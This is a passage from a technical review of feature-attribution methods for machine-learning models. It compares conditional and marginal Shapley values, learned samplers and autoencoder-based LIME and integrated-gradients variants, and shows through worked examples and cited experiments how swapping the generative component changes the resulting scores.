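**The directly trained value function** skips the completions. A network $g$ takes the partly masked file and learns to predict the explained model's output on the full one, by minimising

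$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr|^2$$

over training cases and random sets $S$. The best prediction under squared error is the average. If half the applicants with a given level of savings get an output of 0 and the other half get 2, the best single guess is 1. The network therefore approaches $v(S)$ without generating any applicants. It needed roughly a tenth as many runs of $f$ as the masked VAE in Frye and colleagues' experiments. But it has to be retrained for every explained model, while one masked VAE can serve every model trained on the same data.

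One of their datasets had only ten yes/no features, about people's drug use, so they could compute the correct averages by counting matching cases. The explained model predicted whether each person had taken LSD. The squared error was 0.0536 for the masked VAE, 0.0441 for the value network and 0.0634 for marginal completions. Even the correct averages had an error of 0.0436, because a subset of the features does not fully determine the model's output. Subtracting that minimum leaves the mean squared error in $v(S)$. Its square root, in units of probability, is about 0.10 for the VAE, 0.02 for the value network and 0.14 for marginal completions.

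Frye and colleagues also repeated the training ten times and reported the standard deviation of the error as a measure of stability. It was 0.0007 for the VAE and 0.0002 for the network. These figures don't show that the scores were stable, because two runs can have equal average errors and still err in opposite directions for the same person.

### How the learned completions can fail

A masked VAE may change the feature values it is given. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that its training does not guarantee that a decoded case will match $x_S$. When they trained one on CIFAR-10 photographs, its completions changed unmasked parts of the picture, including the colour of a bird and the right ear of a dog.

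In the example with correlation 0.8, suppose the decoder returns an average of 0.9 for $x_1$ when given $x_1 = 1$. Then $v(\{1\})$ falls to 0.9, and the scores become $(0.55, 0.45)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.4)$. Pasting the known values back over the decoded case would restore $v(\{1\})$ to 1. This would not fully solve the problem, because the sampler would still have generated the rest of the case to match the wrong values. For example, the original bird's head might end up on a body of another colour.

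Yeh and colleagues prove that a value network with the lowest possible training error returns the average output over the training cases that match $x_S$ exactly. With continuous features, usually only one training case matches, so $g(x_S)$ equals $f(x)$ once any feature is known. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives every feature the same Shapley value. For $f = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, the scores would be $(0.5, 0.5)$ whatever the true correlation.

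Yeh and colleagues concede that strong regularisation can prevent this, and Frye and colleagues chose their network's settings on held-out data, which also discourages memorising. The risk is greatest for unusual inputs. In one test by Yeh and colleagues, the model was $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and the input $(3,-3,10)$ had an extreme value for a third feature that the model ignores. After 100,000 training cases, a directly trained value function still gave that feature more credit than the average of the other two. A method that drew completions from an estimated distribution gave it nearly zero relative importance with more than 10,000 cases. However, the value function was a nearest-neighbour regressor, which is more prone to this failure than a well-regularised network.

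### A bound on the change in scores

Two samplers that are similar enough give similar scores. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose $f$ lies between 0 and 1 and, for every set $S$, the distributions of the two samplers' completions are within a total variation distance of $\delta$. Then the average of $f$ differs by at most $\delta$ between the samplers, so $|v(S) - v'(S)| \le \delta$.

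In the Shapley formula, the weights $w_S$ on the differences $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$ sum to 1. Each difference contains two values, and each value can move by $\delta$:

$$|\phi_i - \phi'_i| \le \sum_S w_S\Bigl(|v(S\cup\{i\}) - v'(S\cup\{i\})| + |v(S)-v'(S)|\Bigr) \le 2\delta.$$

Two scores can move in opposite directions, so the bound guarantees their order only if they are more than $4\delta$ apart. If income scored 0.30 and debt 0.26, the samplers would have to differ by less than 0.01 to guarantee that income still ranks above debt.

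The bound can also be much larger than the actual change. Suppose the model returns 1 if $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, with the same input and samplers as before. When $x_2 = 1$ is known, the probability that $x_1$ is positive is 0.50 under the sampler with no correlation and 0.91 under the one with correlation 0.8. The scores change from $(0.50, 0)$ to about $(0.30, 0.20)$. The total variation distance is about 0.43, so the bound is 0.85, but each score changes by only about 0.20.

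In high dimensions, $\delta$ is hard to measure. The definition covers every set of known features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. For any one set, a user can draw thousands of completions from both samplers, but would need the samplers' densities to compute the distance exactly. Training a classifier to tell the two samplers' completions apart gives only a lower bound on $\delta$, which a better classifier might raise. The distance can also be large when the difference between the samplers has little effect on the model's output. If one sampler always fills in an income of £20,000 and the other £20,001, $\delta$ is 1, the maximum, although the loan model may return almost the same output for both.

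The averages $v(S)$ and $v'(S)$ are easier to compare directly, since each is a single number. If they differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every set $S$, the same derivation shows that each score changes by at most $2\epsilon$. This bound applies only to the model and input used in the comparison, and checking a random sample of sets does not rule out a larger difference on the others.

Comparing a sampler with the true distribution is even harder, because the data rarely contain several observations with the same known values. Chen and colleagues note that the correct averages are unknown except in very simple cases, such as synthetic Gaussian data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two software packages, shapr and xplainfi, do not provide confidence intervals with established coverage for their conditional Shapley importances. Users therefore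 cannot tell how much of a score might be estimation error.

### How far scores moved in comparisons

Chen and colleagues listed the effect of imperfect samplers on the scores as a question for future work. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) took up part of this question in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, where they compared samplers and value functions on tabular data. They found that a parametric formula was generally most accurate when its assumptions about the distribution were nearly right. When the distribution was unknown, they recommended either a generative model or a regression model of a similar form to $f$.

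In *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane kept the classifiers fixed and replaced the samplers. They generated artificial movement recordings from known distributions, so they could compute the correct scores. One learned sampler was a VAE designed to fill in any missing part of its input. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) had applied this kind of VAE to Shapley values. Another sampler used flow matching, which trains a model to transform noise gradually into data. The table gives the error in the scores for time windows, measured as 1 minus their correlation with the correct scores.

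| Sampler | Gaussian data | Heavy-tailed data | Skeleton-like data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Flow matching | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Exact conditional distribution | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Even sampling from the exact distribution gives some error, because every sampler estimated each average from only five draws. The VAE had a lower error than the exact distribution, presumably because its completions varied less from draw to draw. Its low error is therefore not proof that it learned the distribution correctly.

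On the Gaussian data, filling the gaps with zeros gave exactly the correct marginal scores. Papillon and colleagues measured an error of 0.25 between those scores and the correct conditional ones, so switching between two perfect samplers reduced the correlation to 0.75. The flow-matching sampler was meant to estimate the conditional scores, but its error was 0.41, larger than that of zero-filling, which ignores the known values. Some of the 0.41 comes from using only five draws.

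These errors are measured against the correct scores, so they only loosely limit how much the scores from two learned samplers can differ. For a single recording where the VAE's scores correlated at 0.88 with the correct ones and the flow's at 0.59, the correlation between the two sets of scores could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.90. Papillon and colleagues also ran the classifier on the average of the completions, whereas the usual definition averages the classifier's outputs. For $f(x) = x^2$ and completions of −1 and 1, their procedure gives 0 and the usual one gives 1. The errors may therefore differ in size under the usual definition.

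Real data comes with no correct scores for comparison. For time windows in electrocardiograms, Papillon and colleagues measured how well the summed scores of hidden windows predicted the drop in the classifier's output. The correlation was 0.85 with the VAE and 0.63 with flow matching. Each sampler also filled in the hidden windows when its own scores were tested, so the test changed along with the explanation.

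Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a value network to hide the importance of sex in a model that predicted income from census data. The network's validation error barely changed, from 0.0278 to 0.0277, but the average score for sex fell by more than half. Validation error can therefore fail to reveal a large change in scores, though the experiment doesn't measure how much scores usually vary, because ordinary retraining doesn't target any particular score.

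### Whether an unused feature should receive credit

If the features have a correlation of 0.8, the sampler that gives savings a value of 0.4 has learned the data correctly, but researchers disagree about whether the resulting explanation is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional values confuse association with causation and recommended marginal values for almost all uses, as Sarpong and Commey recount. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management, because marginal values depend on the model's outputs for combinations of features that never occur.

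Frye and colleagues support conditional values with an experiment on hidden bias. They trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for responding to the field for sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of cases, but the average marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. An auditor who saw only the marginal scores might clear the second network of bias, although it made almost the same predictions as the first.

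Unrealistic completions can also give wrong answers when nobody is trying to hide anything. In another test by Frye and colleagues, a detector looked for outliers among cases with 20 features, where outliers broke the usual pattern in the first five. Marginal values failed to give those five the highest scores in about a quarter of the cases with little noise and two thirds of those with the most noise. Combining features from different cases had created outliers. Conditional values made far fewer errors. However, Frye and colleagues computed both kinds of values from the known distributions, so the test does not show how well a learned sampler would have done.

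Someone who wants to know which features the model uses has good reason to prefer marginal values. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index high importance, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. Conditional values describe how learning a feature's value changes the output we expect, not how changing the feature would affect the output. A loan applicant who saw a conditional score of 0.4 for savings might save more, but that would not change the output of $f = x_1$.

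Chen and colleagues accept both kinds, marginal values for finding which inputs the function uses and conditional values for finding which information predicts its output. Marginal values need no learned sampler, only a set of past cases, but they can differ between two models that give the same output on every realistic input. Conditional values are the same for two such models if the sampler is exact and generates only realistic cases, but replacing the sampler can change them. If an explanation is meant as a claim about $f$ alone, the marginal score of 0 for savings is correct, provided that $f$ behaves sensibly on the unrealistic files used to compute it.

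Realistic completions do not necessarily help the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit in which conditional values significantly raised analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy.

### Restricting marginal completions to realistic cases

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, as marginal values do, but discards any completed case outside a region $Z$ where realistic data lie:

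$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\bigr].$$

The $do$ notation means setting the features to those values instead of observing them. If two models differ by at most $\epsilon$ inside $Z$, their values $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\epsilon$, however much the models differ outside $Z$.

Discarding cases brings back some of the dependence between features. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and that $Z$ excludes the pairs $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. For $f = x_1$ at $(1,1)$, fixing $x_2 = 1$ means $x_1$ can only be 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5. The scores are therefore $(0.75, 0.25)$, whereas marginal values would be $(1,0)$. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a larger region brings the scores closer to the marginal ones but includes more unrealistic cases.

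Their main experiment also used $f = x_1$, with normal features and a correlation of 0.85. They used a VAE to estimate a region containing 99.9% of the probability, and explained 500 cases. Marginal values always ranked $x_1$ first. ManifoldShap ranked $x_2$ first in 4% of cases, and conditional values did so in more than 30%. The conditional result follows from the formulas for this model. The conditional scores are $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$ and $\rho x_2/2$, so $x_2$ ranks first whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_2$, which happens about 32% of the time when $\rho = 0.85$.

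They then added $5x_2$ to the model's output only outside the region, so the model's test error remained zero. Marginal values now ranked $x_2$ first in more than half of cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

Taufiq and colleagues built classifiers on two real crime datasets that used only race inside the region and only two invented columns, which they made correlate with race, outside it. Marginal and conditional values both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first. But it had an advantage, because its completions were restricted to the same region that determined which columns the classifiers used. An auditor would have to estimate the region without knowing where a model's behaviour changed.

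The region is therefore another learned component that someone could replace. In the example with three values per feature, an estimate of $Z$ that also excluded the pair $(0,1)$ would leave 1 as the only possible value of $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$. If it excluded $(0,-1)$ as well, to keep the region symmetric, the scores would change from $(0.75, 0.25)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

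## Local surrogates and integration paths built from an autoencoder

An autoencoder can also supply the neighbours for LIME, or the route from baseline to input for a path method like integrated gradients. Both methods still score words or pixels, but replacing the autoencoder can change those scores.

### The surrogate procedure

The original LIME makes neighbours of a text by deleting words from it. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems with this. Deletion leaves fragments that nobody would write, so the classifier's outputs for them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Short texts also have few neighbours. The review title "i love this story" has four words, so deletion can produce only 15 altered versions, one of them empty.

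An autoencoder can produce many more:

1. Encode the case as $z = E(x)$.
2. Choose latent vectors near $z$.
3. Decode each of them into a new case $u$.
4. Query the explained model for $f(u)$.
5. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually by LIME's weighted regression, and read the scores off its coefficients.

*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) lets the user swap the method that generates neighbours, and offers four. The first picks a real training case within a radius $r$ and adds Gaussian noise. The second does the same after compressing the data with principal component analysis. The third encodes the case with a VAE, adds a random number between $-r$ and $r$ to every latent, and decodes the result. The fourth, for text, swaps one word for another whose learned word vector lies within $r$.

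The choice of neighbours can reverse an explanation. In one test, Botari and colleagues used a network that predicted the distance along a spiral from two coordinates, and explained its output at $(0, 8)$, where the spiral runs almost horizontally. LIME, which added Gaussian noise in all directions, gave high importance to the vertical coordinate. Drawing neighbours from near the real data gave high importance to the horizontal coordinate instead. Botari and colleagues count LIME's result as wrong because many of its neighbours fell off the spiral, where the network had no training data. The dispute over marginal and conditional Shapley values applies here too, since LIME's result may be a correct description of what the network does off the spiral.

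They used only one of their generators on each dataset, so the experiments do not show how much the results for the same case would differ between two learned generators.

### Where the autoencoder affects the fit

The decoder determines which neighbours a local surrogate is fitted to. Suppose a loan model's output equals income, and an autoencoder has learned only the "prosperity" latent, so that income and home ownership rise by equal amounts in every decoded file. Any coefficients on income and home ownership that sum to 1 then fit the outputs perfectly. A regression with a small penalty on squared coefficients would give $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, although the model ignores home ownership. If the autoencoder varied the two features separately, the same regression would give very nearly $(1, 0)$.

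Rescaling the latents can also change the attribution. Suppose a model returns 1 for applicants with above-average income and 0 for the rest, and an applicant's income, measured relative to the average, is 0.5. If the latent equals this income and $r = 1$, the neighbours' incomes range from −0.5 to 1.5, and an unweighted regression line has a slope of 0.56. If a new encoder multiplies the latent by 10 and its decoder divides by 10, the same $r$ gives incomes from 0.4 to 0.6. The model returns 1 for all of them, so the slope is 0. A VAE's prior discourages such rescaling, but nothing in a plain autoencoder prevents it.

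An autoencoder can also be used to measure how far the neighbours are from the case. In ALIME, an earlier method that Cai and colleagues describe, the neighbours come from the original feature space and the autoencoder only helps to measure this distance. That can still change the fit, because LIME weights each neighbour by $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$. A neighbour at distance $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.018 and one at distance $\sigma$ has 0.37, so an encoder that reduced a neighbour's distance from $2\sigma$ to $\sigma$ would give it 20 times as much weight in the regression.

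Nor does the procedure guarantee that the autoencoder can reproduce the case being explained. ABELE, an explainer for image classifiers by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, is exposed to this problem. It uses an adversarial autoencoder, whose training includes a discriminator, a network that judges whether a latent vector could have come from the prior. A genetic algorithm searches for latent vectors near $z$, some of which decode to images of the same class and some to images of other classes. The discriminator rejects implausible ones. ABELE then fits a decision tree to the remaining latent vectors and decodes new images that satisfy the tree's rule for the original class. The score of pixel $i$ is its median difference from these images:

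$$s_i = \operatorname{median}_{\tilde x}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i).$$

A score near zero means that a pixel has to stay as it is, and a larger score means that it can vary without changing the class. Reconstruction errors directly affect these scores. If the decoder draws every stroke at a brightness of 0.7 where the original has 1, the stroke's pixels score 0.3 and appear free to vary, even if the classifier depends on them. On test images, the typical reconstruction error was about 44 for handwritten digits and 45 for CIFAR-10 photographs, where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

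The tree also depends on the latent axes. Each branch compares one latent with a threshold, so the tree can still group the neighbours the same way if an encoder rescales or bends a single latent without changing the order of its values. After a rotation, however, the tree may need many comparisons to approximate a split that previously took one.

Guidotti and colleagues measured how much the maps changed when they added noise to an image. On digits, the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image averaged 0.380 for ABELE and 1.485 for LIME. They attribute ABELE's smaller changes to its adversarial autoencoder, a kind of network that others use to remove noise from images. If so, the result depends on the particular autoencoder as well as the method. They left the effects of the number of latents, the strictness of the discriminator and the type of autoencoder to future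 work.

### Exchanging the generator in XPROA

Cai and colleagues did exchange the generator in XPROA, their method for explaining text classifiers. XPROA starts from 20 real texts that the classifier puts in the opposite class, choosing those with latent vectors nearest to that of the text being explained. It interpolates between pairs of these landmarks and keeps the points that still decode to the opposite class. It then interpolates from those points towards the explained text and decodes the points along the way. The closest new texts of the opposite class become the next landmarks. After several rounds, XPROA has up to 400 neighbours from both sides of the decision boundary, and it fits a linear regression on the words they contain to get the scores.

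Because the neighbours contain new words, XPROA can score words that are not in the explained text. For the restaurant review "the desserts were very bland", it gave notable scores to "sausage" and "rooms". One generated neighbour praised the sausage, but the classifier still labelled it negative. Cai and colleagues checked the training data and found "sausage" more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, so the classifier had probably learned a spurious link between the word and negative reviews. XPROA could not have exposed this link if its generator had never produced the word.

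They set two requirements for a generator:

- **Reconstruction:** decoding an encoded text should return that text. Otherwise the neighbourhood forms around some other case.
- **Locality:** similar texts should have nearby latent vectors, so that neighbours in latent space are also neighbours as texts.

Their preferred generator is a denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE), which learns to restore texts from corrupted copies. In the experiment they replaced it with a VAE with the same network structure and varied the number of latents in both. The model being explained was a neural network that classified the titles of Amazon product reviews as positive or negative with 78% accuracy. They trained the generators on 200,000 other titles. This experiment did not include the Yelp restaurant reviews used in the paper's wider comparisons.

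To judge the explanations, Cai and colleagues edited each text as its scores suggested. They masked words that counted towards the predicted class, repeated words that counted against it, and added influential words from the neighbours. The confidence drop is the total fall in the classifier's confidence. They also report the drop per edit and the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop after each of $l$ successive edits:

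$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac1l\sum_{i=1}^{l}\bigl[f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\bigr],$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the text after the first $i$ edits. AOPC rewards a correct ranking. If two edits take the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, it is 0.5. If the weaker edit comes first and the confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.3, it is 0.4.

| Latents | Reconstruction loss, DAAE | Reconstruction loss, VAE | Confidence drop, DAAE | Confidence drop, VAE | Drop per edit, DAAE | Drop per edit, VAE | AOPC, DAAE | AOPC, VAE |
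|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.77 | 25.23 | 0.464 | 0.329 | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.289 |
| 64 | 5.47 | 25.72 | 0.528 | 0.268 | 0.235 | 0.196 | 0.411 | 0.235 |
| 96 | 4.18 | 27.00 | 0.557 | 0.296 | 0.236 | 0.215 | 0.435 | 0.264 |
| 128 | 3.93 | 27.75 | 0.567 | 0.332 | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.437 | 0.299 |

With 128 latents, replacing the DAAE with the VAE reduced the confidence drop from 0.567 to 0.332. LIME, which needs no generator, reached 0.343 on the same classifier, with an AOPC of 0.331. XPROA's whole advantage over LIME on these two measures therefore came from a suitable generator. The drop per edit barely changed, which suggests that the VAE version mostly found fewer influential words, rather than words with less influence.

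For example, given the title "stay the hell away from this book", the DAAE produced neighbours such as "stay the hell away for this book", while the VAE produced "where s roy with the rest?". A regression on texts like the VAE's can't estimate what "hell" or "away" contributed, because those words hardly occur in them.

The choice of search mattered at least as much as the choice of generator. When Cai and colleagues kept the DAAE but searched the latent space with ABELE's genetic algorithm, the confidence drop fell to 0.281. The search tended to converge on near-copies of a single text.

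They conclude that relying on a latent space nobody can inspect "may undermine the trustworthiness of the derived explanations", and they call for a process to certify generators before anyone uses them in explanations. The experiment supports part of this by showing that a generator which fails both requirements gives poor explanations, but it does not show that two adequate generators would disagree. The DAAEs with 96 and 128 latents had nearly equal averages, but the table does not compare the scores they gave to the same words. It also has only one figure for each setting and no repeated trainings, so we can't tell how much a new seed alone would have changed the results.

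### An alternative without a generator

Cai and colleagues also propose XPROB, which makes neighbours by editing real texts. It selects 80 texts of the opposite class that share distinctive words with the explained text, and inserts the explained text's words into them one at a time. A word $w$ can go between two existing words or replace a stretch of text from position $i$ to position $j$. XPROB chooses the place that maximises

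$$e^{-(j-i)}\;P(w \mid \text{word before})\;P(w \mid \text{word after}),$$

with both probabilities counted from a collection of 20,000 texts. The first factor discourages long replacements. Anyone can trace how a particular neighbour came about, though the results are often ungrammatical, as in "love very poor story".

XPROB did about as well as XPROA. For the neural networks, its confidence drop was 0.610 on Amazon titles and 0.819 on Yelp reviews, compared with 0.567 and 0.827 for XPROA. Its AOPC was slightly higher on Amazon and lower on Yelp. It took 0.8 seconds per explanation on the Amazon network, while XPROA took 4.6.

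XPROB's scores also varied least when the wording changed. Cai and colleagues put 200 adjective-noun pairs into five templates, such as "The soup is delicious" and "Very delicious soup", and compared the two words' scores across the templates. The average cosine similarity was 0.888 for XPROB, 0.863 for a text version of ABELE, 0.819 for LIME and 0.776 for XPROA. The generator stayed the same throughout, so the test measures sensitivity to the input.

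XPROB also has a replaceable part, its collection of texts. The confidence drop was 0.539 with 2,000 texts and stayed between 0.593 and 0.609 with 5,000 to 80,000. These figures compare collections of different sizes, so they don't show how much the result varies between collections of the same size. The paper reports the 20,000-text setting twice, with an AOPC of 0.456 in one place and 0.473 in the other, so differences of that size may just be variation between runs.

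Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024) add an argument about complexity in their later XPROB paper, *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*. They infer that a generator often has capabilities a classifier lacks, because developers can readily turn a generative model into a classifier but not the reverse. An explanation built on a generator may therefore use a more complicated black box to explain the original one. This is a good reason to test the generator, but complexity alone does not make the scores depend on which generator the user chose.

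### Integration paths through a VAE

The path method in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* comes with a more reassuring test. It explains why a classifier is unsure about an image. The quantity it attributes is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H(x) = -\sum_c f_c(x)\log f_c(x),$$

which is 0 when the classifier is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely.

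The VAE supplies the baseline as well as the path. With $m$ latents and a measure $d$ of the difference between images, the method looks for the latent vector that minimises

$$d\bigl(G(z), x\bigr) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_j z_j^2,$$

subject to the classifier being almost certain that $G(z)$ belongs to the class it predicted for $x$. The result is a baseline image that resembles the original without its ambiguity. A second search, without the condition on certainty, finds the latent vector that best reproduces $x$. The path is the decoded straight line between these two vectors, followed by a short straight line in pixel space from the reconstruction to $x$ itself.

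Because the baseline's entropy is close to zero, the scores sum to approximately $H(x)$ whichever VAE the user has trained. A rotation of the latents changes nothing either, since it preserves both $\sum_j z_j^2$ and straight lines. But another VAE may decode the journey differently. Let the explained quantity be $x_1x_2$, with a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. A decoder that passes through $(t, t)$ gives scores of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. One that passes through $(t, t^2)$ gives

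$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac13, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 t\cdot 2t\,dt = \tfrac23.$$

Both decoders reproduce the endpoints exactly, and both sets of scores sum to 1.

The researchers trained VAEs with different numbers of latents on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. For a VAE with 32 latents, they also varied how they altered the images before training. One measure is how quickly the entropy falls as pixels reappear in a blurred image in the order of their scores. The other is the largest share of the uncertainty that blurring the highest-scoring pixels can remove, at the 1% and 5% points of the curve. Higher values are better for both measures.

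| Latents | Removed, digits, 1% | Removed, digits, 5% | Entropy curve, digits | Removed, clothing, 1% | Removed, clothing, 5% | Entropy curve, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.474 | 0.738 | 0.999 | 0.165 | 0.350 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.661 | 0.845 | 0.999 | 0.192 | 0.374 | 0.916 |
| 16 | 0.704 | 0.846 | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.393 | 0.919 |
| 32 | 0.743 | 0.868 | 0.999 | 0.204 | 0.395 | 0.925 |
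| 32, changed augmentation | 0.687 | 0.876 | 0.999 | 0.184 | 0.403 | 0.930 |
| 64 | 0.752 | 0.877 | 0.999 | 0.203 | 0.392 | 0.922 |
| 128 | 0.756 | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.206 | 0.400 | 0.925 |
| 259 | 0.762 | 0.884 | 0.999 | 0.204 | 0.405 | 0.927 |

The researchers describe performance as consistent once the latent space is large enough. They attribute this to the penalty on $z_j^2$, which keeps the baseline and the path close to realistic images. They also report no significant difference from other changes to the training schedule.

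The results support this from 32 latents upwards, but vary a good deal below that. With four latents, the method removed 47% of the uncertainty about digits at the 1% point, no more than ordinary integrated gradients with a plain baseline did in the paper's main comparison. At the 5% point, it removed much more. The constant score of 0.999 is uninformative, because ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.998 on the same measure. Changing the augmentation lowered the 1% score for digits from 0.743 to 0.687, a larger difference than the full spread of scores between 32 and 259 latents.

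The test with different VAEs also used datasets where the path matters little. On both digits and clothing, a straight line in pixel space from the same kind of baseline removed slightly more uncertainty than the VAE's path. The VAE's path had a clear advantage on photographs of faces, which the test did not include. For a classifier that detects smiles, the VAE's path removed 32% of the uncertainty at the 5% point, compared with 18% for the straight line.

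Even if the average stayed the same, individual attributions could change. Suppose a classifier is uncertain whether a digit is a 5 or a 6, and blurring either of two strokes would remove the uncertainty. An attribution map computed with one VAE might highlight only the left stroke, while a map computed with another might highlight only the right. The maps would have no highlighted pixels in common, even though blurring the pixels highlighted in either one would remove all the uncertainty.

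These results conflict with those for XPROA less than they seem to. With a DAAE, XPROA's performance improved with the number of latents and then levelled off, as the path method's did. With the VAE it showed no such trend, and the large loss came from that VAE's inability to reproduce the texts. The path method is partly protected from that failure because it searches for a good reconstruction and then closes the remaining gap in pixel space. XPROA has no such step, and there is no short straight line from a reconstructed sentence about Roy back to the original about a book.

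### Reruns with the same generator

Explanations that rely on random neighbours also vary from run to run when every component stays the same. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) measured this variation for LIME on photographs. Ordinary LIME fills each hidden patch with the patch's average colour. LIME-G fills it with plausible content invented by DeepFill, an inpainting network. LILI, the paper's own method, uses a newer inpainting network called LaMa.

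They explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times with each method. The classifier, the division into patches and the inpainter stayed fixed, and only the random choice of hidden patches changed. For the ten patches with the largest average scores, they computed Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement between the rankings to 1 for identical rankings. With $R$ runs and no ties, it converts to the average rank correlation between two runs:

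$$\bar r = \frac{RW - 1}{R - 1}.$$

| Method | Filling | Mean $W$ | Standard deviation across images | Average correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Average colour | 0.889 | 0.080 | 0.88 |
| LILI | LaMa | 0.852 | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 0.723 | 0.184 | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.69 between a DeepFill explanation and a LaMa explanation could be mistaken for an effect of changing the generator, but two DeepFill explanations agree no better. Any comparison of generators therefore needs the agreement between explanations from the same generator as a control.

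More realistic fillings did not generally make the rankings more repeatable. Average colours gave the most repeatable rankings, although LaMa's fillings were more realistic. On a standard measure of how far generated images depart from real ones, where lower is better, LaMa scored 6.7, average colours 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5.

Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, an inpainter's filling depends on the whole combination of patches LIME hides, whereas an average colour stays the same whichever other patches are hidden. If an object covers two patches, the inpainter may erase it only when both are hidden, and a linear surrogate cannot represent that. Second, in this test they enlarged the hidden areas by 5 pixels for both inpainters, which made neighbouring patches overlap. They did not test the two explanations separately.

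They enlarged the hidden areas because LaMa could otherwise rebuild an object from traces left at the edges. It did this in a photograph of three rose hips, so hiding the fruit barely affected the classifier. Enlarging the areas by 8 pixels made LaMa fill the gap with background, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. An inpainter can therefore be too good at reconstruction for this purpose, whereas XPROA did worse when its generator reconstructed badly.

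One of their examples almost directly tests a replacement. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster as the most important patch, while LIME-G and eight versions of LIME with different fixed colours did not. The gradient suggested that the plaster influenced the classifier. A single picture is not enough to determine how much of the disagreement came from the inpainter and how much from the random choice of hidden patches.

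## Autoencoder factors and concept vectors as the features

Replacing LIME's inpainter or XPROA's text generator changes the cases the method compares, but it still scores patches or words. When a learned component supplies the features, replacing it can also change what the scores refer to. In explanations of image classifiers, such features are often the latents of an autoencoder, or directions in the classifier's activations that match named concepts such as "striped".

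### Semantic Shapley values

De Mijolla and colleagues use the name semantic Shapley values for Shapley values that divide credit among latents. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f\bigl(G(z_S(x),\, z_{\bar S}(x'))\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The method encodes the image $x$ and another image $x'$ drawn at random from the data. It keeps the latents in $S$ from $x$, takes the rest from $x'$, decodes the combination and runs $f$ on the result. Averaging the output over many $x'$ gives $v(S)$, and the usual formula uses these values to compute each latent's score.

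The method was tested on dSprites, a set of synthetic pictures of simple shapes generated from five known factors: shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The model being explained was a hand-written rule that sorted pictures into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half. Averaged over the data, vertical position and scale received nearly all the credit, as they should. In one picture, a large shape lay entirely in the bottom half. Its vertical position received most of the credit for the predicted class, "no white pixels in the top half", and its scale received a negative score because large shapes usually reach into the top half.

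This test shows that the scores are sensible when the latents line up with the true factors. It used only one pre-trained autoencoder, so it does not show how the scores would differ with another. Latents that ran along the picture's two diagonals would have split the attribution for vertical position between them, much as Team B's sum and difference split the attribution for income.

De Mijolla and colleagues also used the Fourier transform as an encoder. It rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shapes to fine texture, and has an exact inverse. Its features don't depend on a seed or training set, but a frequency means less to most readers than "age" or "glasses". Using this encoder, they found that an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs relied on fine detail, while one trained to resist adversarial changes relied on broad structure.

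### What disentanglement was meant to secure

Disentanglement training is meant to give each latent one meaning, usually by making the latents statistically independent. The autoencoder for dSprites, a β-TCVAE, is trained with a penalty on dependence between latents. Independence would especially help semantic Shapley values. Mixing latents from two images would produce realistic combinations, and conditional and marginal Shapley values for the latents would be equal, so the dispute over which kind to use would no longer matter.

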